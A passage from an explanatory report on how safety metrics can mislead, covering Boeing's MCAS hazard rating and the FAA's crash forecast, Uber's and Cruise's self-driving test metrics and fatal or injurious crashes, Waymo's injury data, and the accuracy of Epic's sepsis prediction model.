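Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to fly the MAX without extra simulator training. Notes from a 2013 meeting include a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. Because the manual left MCAS out, most MAX pilots did not know it existed. None of this proves that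 anyone deliberately chose too low a hazard class, and the House committee found it hard to tell deception from poor judgement.

### Three flights with a faulty sensor

The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with three flights on which a false sensor reading activated MCAS. On all three, the stick shaker started around take-off, the speed and altitude readings on the captain's side were wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down once the crew retracted the flaps.

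The first was a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, on which the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The crew countered several activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain then cut power to the trim motor with the cutout switches, restored it, saw the problem return and cut the power again. The crew used manual trim for the rest of the flight and landed safely. They had found the right solution, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would do so immediately.

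On 29 October 2018, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, with the same difference between the sensors. After the first activations, the pilots lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The flight data contain no sign that the crew recognised a runaway stabiliser, although they repeatedly trimmed the nose back up, which was the first response Boeing expected.

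The third flight was Ethiopian Airlines 302, which left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the reading from the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain only partly corrected the first activation of MCAS. After the second, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, which was the correct procedure, but too late for it to work as Boeing had assumed. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight data show two short movements of the electric trim, which suggests that somebody had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

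The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. Training, experience and the design of the aircraft also influence how quickly a crew recognises a fault, so the NTSB did not attribute the pilots' responses to the alerts alone.

### The FAA's forecast of 15 more crashes

Between the two crashes, the FAA had an opportunity to reconsider the assumption about pilots. On 7 November 2018, it issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches off. In December, it estimated the remaining risk using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which calculates how many accidents a known defect is likely to cause. The FAA estimated that if it did nothing beyond the directive, there would be more than 15 fatal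 crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, which it put at 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years.

The forecast depended on another estimate of how pilots would behave. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported from a congressional hearing that the FAA assumed 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds. The predicted number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews who fail, so if one crew in ten failed instead of one in a hundred, the prediction would rise to about 150.

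The forecast also implies roughly how often the FAA expected MCAS to activate falsely. If one such event in a hundred ends in a crash, 15 crashes imply 1,500 events, or about one every 290,000 flight hours if each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year. This rate is well within the limit for a major failure, but about 35 times the limit for a hazardous failure and nearly 3,500 times the limit for a catastrophic one. MCAS could have met its numerical target while being far too unreliable for the harm it could do. The rating and the FAA's acceptance of it are on record, so the case counts as *documented*, although the NTSB report does not give the failure probability that Boeing calculated.

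Despite the forecast, the FAA let the MAX keep flying. It regarded the directive as a temporary measure and expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019. Boeing told a pilots' union in late November that the fix might take about six weeks. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to the House committee's staff by saying that "pilots are part of the system". The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, testified that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash, but he later wrote that the agency had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS.

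The FAA's own figures help explain the decision. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would amount to one every 9,600 aircraft-years. Only a few hundred MAXs were in service, so the chance of another crash before July 2019 was about 2%. But if half of all crews failed to cope, a crash by then was more likely than not. The second crash came three months after the calculation. A wrong assumption about pilots is a much better explanation than extremely bad luck, though bad luck is possible. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after every other aviation authority had done so.

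Congress later ordered an outside review of the risk method. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published the review as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the method produced very precise numbers that relied on subjective judgements where data were missing.

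### Boeing's defence

Boeing told the NTSB that its assumptions about pilots were based on FAA guidance, and the NTSB agreed they were consistent with it. The FAA's flight testing guide assumes that a pilot will take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces. Other FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognise and correct a runaway stabiliser within about four seconds. After the first crash, Boeing reviewed its work on MCAS and found no violation of the rules. The FAA reached the same conclusion in a draft review from early 2019.

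These findings reasonably answer the charge that Boeing broke the rules, though perhaps not completely. The NTSB pointed out that the FAA lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly partly because manufacturers must also show that their systems and warnings minimise crew errors. The regulations also call for an analysis of the warnings a crew would receive. But the NTSB acknowledged that the FAA had given manufacturers no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

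The defence is much weaker as an argument that MCAS deserved its hazard class. Boeing had a test result that cast doubt on the guidance's default assumption about pilots. That assumption was also poorly supported. An international panel of aviation regulators, quoted by the House committee, found no studies behind the FAA's reaction times and noted that pilots in real accidents may take considerably longer. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already warned in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

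The FAA defined the hazard classes, and Boeing chose which one applied to MCAS. The classes were strict enough, because the rules for a catastrophic failure would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor. The FAA could have challenged Boeing's rating, but it had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing's staff, and the information it received about MCAS was scattered among different offices. The international panel thought that if the FAA's engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required a separate technical review, which would probably have revealed how dangerous it was.

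### Changes to certification since the crashes

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said manufacturers that assume pilots will respond quickly and correctly to a failure should consider every alert that could accompany that failure, on the MAX and on other airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions, include those methods in its rules, and require cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

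Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The Act strengthened the FAA's direct oversight and added requirements to assess safety and study how crews interact with the aircraft. *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a rule the FAA proposed under the Act, would require manufacturers to give the agency safety-critical information and keep that information up to date. The rule would address one of the main failures with MCAS, but the FAA would still have to recognise the significance of what it receives.

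The FAA also revised its general rules for safety assessments, effective 26 September 2024. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) traces the revision largely to recommendations that working groups had completed by 2010, years before the MAX accidents. The rule mainly concerns hidden faults that become dangerous when combined with a second fault. It does not list the NTSB's 2019 recommendations among those it addresses, but the accompanying guidance does respond to an earlier NTSB recommendation that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology.

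The MAX returned to service after a grounding of about 20 months, with MCAS comparing two sensors. For the MAX 10, the largest version, Boeing agreed to review and update the safety assessments of key systems, including some systems it had not changed. According to Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don't see* (2026), the company redid the assessment of the stall warning system from scratch.

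Other improvements will take longer. In December 2022, Congress waived a deadline that would have required more modern cockpit alerts on the two MAX versions still awaiting certification. In return, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*, it required two additions to the whole MAX fleet: a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which helps to deal with false sensor readings, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The FAA certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. Its approval set the deadlines for the two additions at October 2027 for newly certificated 737s and October 2029 for MAX aircraft already in use.

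The US government wants to make certification faster. In June 2026, the FAA proposed changes that would bring its standards for airliners and engines closer to Europe's (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*). The Department of Transportation (2026) describes the proposal as "deregulatory". The public could comment on it until 24 September. A week later, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for faster approvals, citing long delays and foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*).

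## 2016–2026: Self-driving cars, from driver interventions to crash rates

Companies that test self-driving cars usually seat a person behind the wheel to take over when the software goes wrong. The average distance between takeovers was an early measure of progress, and Uber was still using it when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A car with nobody at the wheel has no takeovers to count, so companies that reached that stage compared their crash rates with those of human drivers. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, published such a comparison in 2023 and revised it five days before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, now has a far longer record, which better shows how much can be learned from a crash rate.

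### Uber's miles per intervention

Uber's self-driving unit tracked the average number of miles between three kinds of event (Autoblog, 2017): interventions of any kind, "critical" interventions, which prevented serious damage or injury, and "bad experiences" such as hard braking or jerky movements. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* gives figures from an internal report on the week of 5 March 2017. On a main road in Scottsdale, Arizona, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions and 2 miles between bad experiences. On a loop around a university campus, they averaged 1.3 and 7 miles, and covered 449 miles without a critical intervention.

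The three averages did not always move together, so Uber could have reported either progress or decline in early 2017, depending on which it chose. In figures leaked to the news site Recode and carried by MyJoyOnline, the average distance between critical interventions fell from 125 miles at the start of February to 50, then rose to 196 in early March. The average distance between bad experiences fell from 4.5 miles in mid-January to 2 miles.

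By early 2018, Uber had a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. 12 News, citing a New York Times report based on about 100 pages of Uber documents, says the cars were struggling to reach it in the months before the Tempe crash, so this case is labelled *not met*. The same report gives about 5,600 miles per intervention for Waymo in California, but the two figures are not comparable. In an earlier filing, Waymo counted 124 takeovers in 636,000 miles and said it had left out many thousands of routine ones, whereas Uber's count could include a car handing back control at the end of a trip.

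Reaching 13 miles would not have shown that the cars were safe either, because the average depends on the operator as well as the car. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Anand that Uber's operators seemed to intervene regularly out of caution. If they became less cautious, the average would rise without any change to the software. Uber later acknowledged, in a safety report quoted in a 2018 Business Insider investigation, that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", because employees might feel pressure not to take control when they should.

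Robbie Miller, who managed Uber's self-driving truck operations, called miles per intervention "not meaningful in terms of safety" and accused companies of inflating it, in a study described in The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). Miller had emailed Uber's management five days before the Tempe crash. In the email, quoted in Sherman's *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018), Miller wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February and that the cars should not be hitting things every 15,000 miles.

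Uber's own records are milder, listing 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car. Miller may have counted minor damage, or damage that happened while a person was driving. Both counts were closer measures of the harm that mattered than the number of takeovers was.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, as an Uber test car approached at about 44 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

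| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
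| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing track of Herzberg's movement across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they met such people routinely, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. When the software could not handle these encounters, the operators took over, and each takeover went into the average with all the others.

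The one-second delay applied to emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that needed very hard or very sudden braking. During that second, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was expected to take over but got no alert when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. If the danger remained after the second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

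The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no means of prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active and its sensors working perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

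That left the operator as the only protection. Like Boeing with MCAS, Uber relied on a quick human response without making sure that it would get one. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact, but it also described long lapses of attention as a typical effect of watching an automated system that usually works.

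Nobody had intervened for the 19 minutes before the crash. By Uber's main metric, the drive was going well.

### How far the metrics influenced the design

A car that brakes hard for a cloud of leaves gives its passengers a bad experience. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains that engineers can make the ride smoother simply by having the car brake for fewer things. The car may then fail to brake for a person. Uber's comfort metric may have led to the delay that kept the brakes off in Tempe, but this tradeoff alone doesn't prove that it did.

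Business Insider viewed internal documents from Uber's self-driving car program. One, written by the product team in November 2017, called for no more than one bad experience per ride in a demonstration planned for the end of the year. Two days later, several engineers wrote that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. Employees also said that managers wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive with a smooth ride.

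In their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason, arguing that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. This agrees with what Uber later told the NTSB about false alarms. A few weeks later, the engineers restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

It is documented that Uber set a comfort target, restricted emergency manoeuvres, and gave false alarms as the reason for the restriction. The claim that the target caused the restriction is an inference from the timing and from what employees told a reporter. One of those employees said only that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Uber could have been motivated by both safety and comfort, since every false alarm endangered the traffic behind and made the ride worse for the passenger.

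There is better evidence that the pursuit of test miles affected staffing. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that this let it put more test cars on the road and that a new tablet had simplified the recording. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees had objected on safety grounds. A second person might have noticed that the operator was watching her phone. Uber reviewed its in-car video infrequently, usually after a complaint, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

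After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on during self-driving, and allowed its own system to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. Testing resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

### Cruise's comparison with human drivers

Cruise's driverless cars had no operators to intervene, so the company counted collisions. *Cruise's Safety Record Over 1 Million Driverless Miles* (Cruise, 2023) covered driverless miles up to February 2023, almost all of them in San Francisco. It reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment, 92% fewer in which Cruise's car was the main contributor, and 73% fewer with a "meaningful risk of injury". Cruise did not state a target in advance, but it treated doing better than human drivers as grounds for expanding to other cities.

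The result depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. The usual national figure is one reported collision every 515,000 miles. Cruise's cars had 36 collisions in a million miles, so on that baseline they would have appeared to crash about 18 times as often as human drivers. Cruise had good reasons to reject the figure, which leaves out unreported minor collisions, counts a crash between two cars only once, and includes quiet rural roads.

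Cruise and General Motors worked with two university institutes to find a better baseline. They recorded 5.6 million miles driven by ride-hail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, excluding faster roads. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* (2023) reports 64.9 crashes per million miles. It reports 11.76 per million miles for crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, which Cruise identified using a threshold based mainly on the change in speed. For crashes to which the driver was the main contributor, Cruise assumed that human drivers are mainly responsible for half of their crashes. On 27 September, Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) used these baselines to revise the reductions to 65%, 94% and 74%.

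The percentages can be turned back into numbers of crashes:

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Cruise's reduction | Cruise crashes this implies in a million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparable crashes | 64.9 | 65% | 23 |
| Cruise's car the main contributor | 32.45 | 94% | 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 74% | 3 |

The first row implies 23 crashes instead of 36 because Cruise excluded contacts too slight for the study of human drivers to have detected. The claim about injury risk rests on three crashes. If crashes occur at random, three in a million miles is consistent with a long-run rate of about 0.6 to 8.8 per million miles. The true reduction could therefore have been as small as 25% or as large as 95%, even if the human baseline was exactly right. Cruise acknowledged that its record was only beginning to gain statistical power. The data suggested that its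 cars had fewer of these crashes than the ride-hail drivers, but were too few to estimate the difference precisely.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a woman entered a San Francisco crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the road when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

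In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together this sequence from two reports Cruise had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineers. Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the road after many kinds of collision. The software wrongly classified this one as a side impact, for which pulling over was the normal response. A camera on the left side showed the woman's lower legs the whole time, but the software did not identify them. The car could have continued for up to 100 feet but stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against her body. The engineers' report concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without looking.

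Cruise emphasised that the Nissan had caused the accident, which is true of the first impact. Koopman points out that the Cruise car still had a chance to avoid the second. According to the engineers' report, the car would not have touched the woman if it had begun to brake as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It had also tracked her and the Nissan on paths about to cross, but had not treated a collision as likely.

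Cruise published its figures, so the case counts as *documented*, although "better than human drivers" was more of a benchmark than a formal target. Cruise may have met the benchmark, but the benchmark did not cover the part of the accident that did much of the harm.

### Why a crash rate could not reveal the fault

A crash rate measures how often a car is in a collision. The October accident would have counted as one collision whether the car stayed where it was or dragged the woman for a block. A fault that appears only after a collision doesn't increase the number of collisions, so no record of crashes per mile, however long, would reveal it. A measure of injuries could reveal it, but only after enough people had been hurt.

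To learn how a car behaves after hitting a pedestrian, testers need records of such collisions or realistic simulations of them. Cruise's first million miles included five collisions with people outside vehicles. In all five, the person had come into contact with a stationary Cruise car, so the collisions gave no evidence of what a moving car does when somebody is underneath it.

After the accident, Cruise reviewed past driving data and ran simulations to estimate how often the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, puts the rate at one every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the accident. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five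 million miles was between 5% and 39%, so the cars would most likely have had none even with the fault present.

The overall record nevertheless influenced the company's response. According to Luu's notes on the law firm's report, safety and engineering staff asked the day after the accident whether to take the fleet off the road, and the chief executive and chief operating officer refused. Koopman reports that the chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the fleet's overall safety record. That record was some evidence that the cars seldom hit people, but it gave no reason to expect that they would behave properly the next time they did, and the October accident suggested they would not.

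Crash rates also leave out near misses. NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise that month after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians. Its summary also lists two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, which would not have affected the company's crash figures.

Cruise made the problem worse by not telling regulators plainly about the dragging, which it left out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. It then recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the car would have stayed where it was with the corrected software.

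### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are the harm people care about most, and they are much rarer than the crashes Cruise counted. By the 3/*n* rule introduced with the Therac-25, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than Kalra and Paddock's human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Cruise's first million miles could therefore show only that its cars killed no more than about 300 people per 100 million miles, roughly 275 times the human benchmark. Five million miles would lower that limit to about 55 times the benchmark. The cars' death rate may have been much lower than that of human drivers, but these distances were too short to show it.

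The safer the human drivers used as the benchmark, the more miles it takes to show that a self-driving car is no worse. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives about one death per 74 million miles for the United States and one per 192 million for the United Kingdom. Showing that a car matches those rates would take about 222 million miles without a death for the US rate and 575 million for the UK rate. A software update can also change how the car drives, so it is questionable whether miles driven with an old version should count towards a new one.

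Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objected that developers don't start from ignorance. They take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and the contributor argues that test miles should add to the confidence those precautions justify. This describes engineers' work more realistically, but it reduces the mileage needed only if the earlier evidence is good. Littlewood and Strigini showed, in calculations for software, how easily the earlier belief can supply most of the confidence.

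### Koopman and Widen's objection to net risk

A company may eventually drive enough miles to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, argue that this is necessary but not enough. The industry usually tests *net* risk, which compares the total harm from automated cars with the total from human drivers, and that total can fall while some people become less safe.

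They illustrate this with deliberately extreme examples. In one, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining one happens because an automated car rolls through a stop sign. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a car that saves 1,000 occupants and kills 100 additional pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 900, but risk would shift from people who chose to ride in a car to people who did not.

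A fleet can also have a low overall crash rate even though its software drives poorly. New cars often have automatic emergency braking, and many older ones do not. If a company installs it in every automated car, the fleet may do better than the average human driver even if the software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Comparing the software with people driving equally well-equipped cars would reveal it. Road type can also distort the comparison. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a mediocre driver can look excellent by driving on safer roads.

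They propose six requirements that a car must meet separately:

- It causes no more harm overall than human drivers in comparable conditions.
- It does not shift risk onto vulnerable groups.
- It does not drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person.
- Its developer follows the industry's safety standards.
- No specific feature is so dangerous that regulators would have to act, whatever the average.
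- Its effects are ethically acceptable and fair.

Because each requirement has its own limit, a very good result on one cannot compensate for failure on another. The third requirement resembles the UK's legal standard for driverless cars, discussed below. The fourth matters most before release, when the cars have driven too few miles to measure a death rate and a company has to argue from its engineering, for instance in a safety case.

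The main argument against strict requirements is that they can lead to more deaths. Cruise cited RAND research projecting that cars just 10% safer than the average driver could prevent 600,000 deaths in the United States over 35 years. If that is right, keeping such cars off the road because of one bad pattern could cause more deaths than it prevents. Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can verify a 10% reduction in deaths during the early years, so it cannot justify early release. They also consider it ethically controversial to expose people to extra risk now to benefit future road users.

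The first reply gets weaker as the mileage grows. Once a company has good evidence that it has greatly reduced harm, the dispute is mainly about values and whether a concentrated or avoidable harm is worse than the same amount of harm spread evenly. Their examples do not settle this, because by their own admission such extreme outcomes are unlikely. So it matters a good deal whether real fleets shift risk in this way.

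### Waymo's record as a test of the objection

Waymo has the strongest data for answering Koopman and Widen. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to the company's benchmark. Waymo also publishes the reduction as a number of crashes, so readers can estimate the totals.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
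|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 1,026 | 185 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 58 | 3 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 94 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 65 | 9 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 44 | 8 |

These numbers are much larger than Cruise's, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The reduction has also been stable. In an earlier analysis covering 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) likewise found 82% fewer injury crashes.

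The last three rows show that pedestrians and cyclists did better than average, which is evidence against the worry that Waymo's cars shift risk from their passengers to people outside. But Koopman and Widen's list of vulnerable groups also includes children, road workers, and people with disabilities that affect their movement or senses. A fleet could be safer for pedestrians in general and still be more dangerous for one of these groups.

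Waymo chose its own benchmark, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made one in 2026. Self-driving companies have to report even trivial contacts, whereas most drivers never report a scraped bumper. The researchers therefore first estimated which crashes a human driver would have had to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, though the study did not find the same advantage in Austin, Texas.

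The IIHS figure need not contradict Waymo's 82%, because it covers all crashes serious enough to report, not only those with injuries. The exception shows that an average over several cities does not guarantee the same result in each. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise or the other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available.

The evidence on deaths is thinner. Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths. After one death, showing the same thing with the same confidence takes about 435 million miles.

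In Austin, the city's school district also reported in late 2025 that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after the company had changed its software to prevent this. An illegal pass in which nobody is hit does not count as a crash, and any effect on the injury rate would be tiny, since cars drive only a small share of their miles near stopped buses. The failure rate has to be measured per encounter with a stopped bus. A car that gets one encounter in fifty wrong could have an excellent record per mile and still be unacceptable on a school route. In November 2026 NHTSA also opened a recall query into Waymo, a procedure for checking whether a recall has fixed the intended problem.

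That month California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because of how they had driven there. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to operate on city streets.

Waymo's record contains no catastrophe, and nothing like Tempe or the dragging in San Francisco, but it does test Koopman and Widen's objection. The crash data show a large reduction in harm, including to the groups outside the car that Waymo measures separately, which is evidence against the fear that a good overall figure must hide a transfer of risk to pedestrians. The school bus cases and the freeway suspension support a different part of the objection, that an average can leave specific dangerous behaviour undetected. California acted on the behaviour without waiting for it to show up in the injury figures.

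Koopman and Widen also warn about failures with a common cause. Unlike individual human drivers, all cars with the same software may make the same mistake on the same night. The 3/*n* rule assumes that failures occur independently and at a steady rate, but a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of cars at once, and the miles driven beforehand would give little warning.

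## 2017–2026: Accuracy targets in medical AI

Developers of medical AI usually report accuracy, meaning how well the software's answers about patients match the truth. Unlike a crash rate, accuracy doesn't count harm directly. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. The company reported good accuracy for a model that predicts sepsis, but researchers at one health system found that the model missed two-thirds of cases. In a second, disputed case, two patients had strokes after sinus surgery with the TruDi navigation system. One of the patients alleges that TruDi's maker aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the system's AI.

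### How a good score can go with many missed cases

In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. A prediction model gives each patient a risk score, and staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold. The table shows invented scores for 100 patients, five of whom develop sepsis.

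| Risk score | Patients who develop sepsis | Patients who do not |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 2 | 4 |
| 4 to 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Below 4 | 1 | 75 |

Suppose the hospital sets the threshold at 8. *Sensitivity* is the share of sepsis patients who trigger an alert, here two out of five, or 40%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, here two out of six, or 33%. Lowering the threshold to 4 would raise sensitivity to 80%, but staff would have to check 24 patients to find four with sepsis, a positive predictive value of 17%.

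Developers most often report the *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Pairing each of the table's 5 patients with sepsis with each of the 95 without it gives 475 pairs. The patient with sepsis is in the higher band in 332 pairs, and both patients are in the same band in 115. If each tie counts as half, the AUC is 389.5 ÷ 475, or 0.82.

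The model's AUC of 0.82 is good, but with the threshold at 8 it misses three of the five patients with sepsis. Much of the AUC comes from the fairly easy task of ranking sick patients above the 75 who are at very low risk. The AUC also does not depend on how common the disease is. If the hospital had ten times as many patients without sepsis, with scores distributed in the same way, the AUC would still be 0.82, but only about 5% of alerts would be correct.

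### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

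In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. This was an external validation, a test on data and sites the developer did not choose. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

With a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, giving a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

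Doctors recognise many cases themselves, so a patient the model misses may still be treated. The model's added value therefore depends on finding patients whom doctors would otherwise treat late. It flagged 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic's claim and the much lower score at Michigan are both documented. But the study measured predictions rather than deaths or injuries, so it is evidence of a misleading metric, not of a catastrophe.

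### Why the two scores differed

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the university that hospitals and departments bill differently, so the codes don't reliably identify who had sepsis. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis, because Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis and its onset differently.

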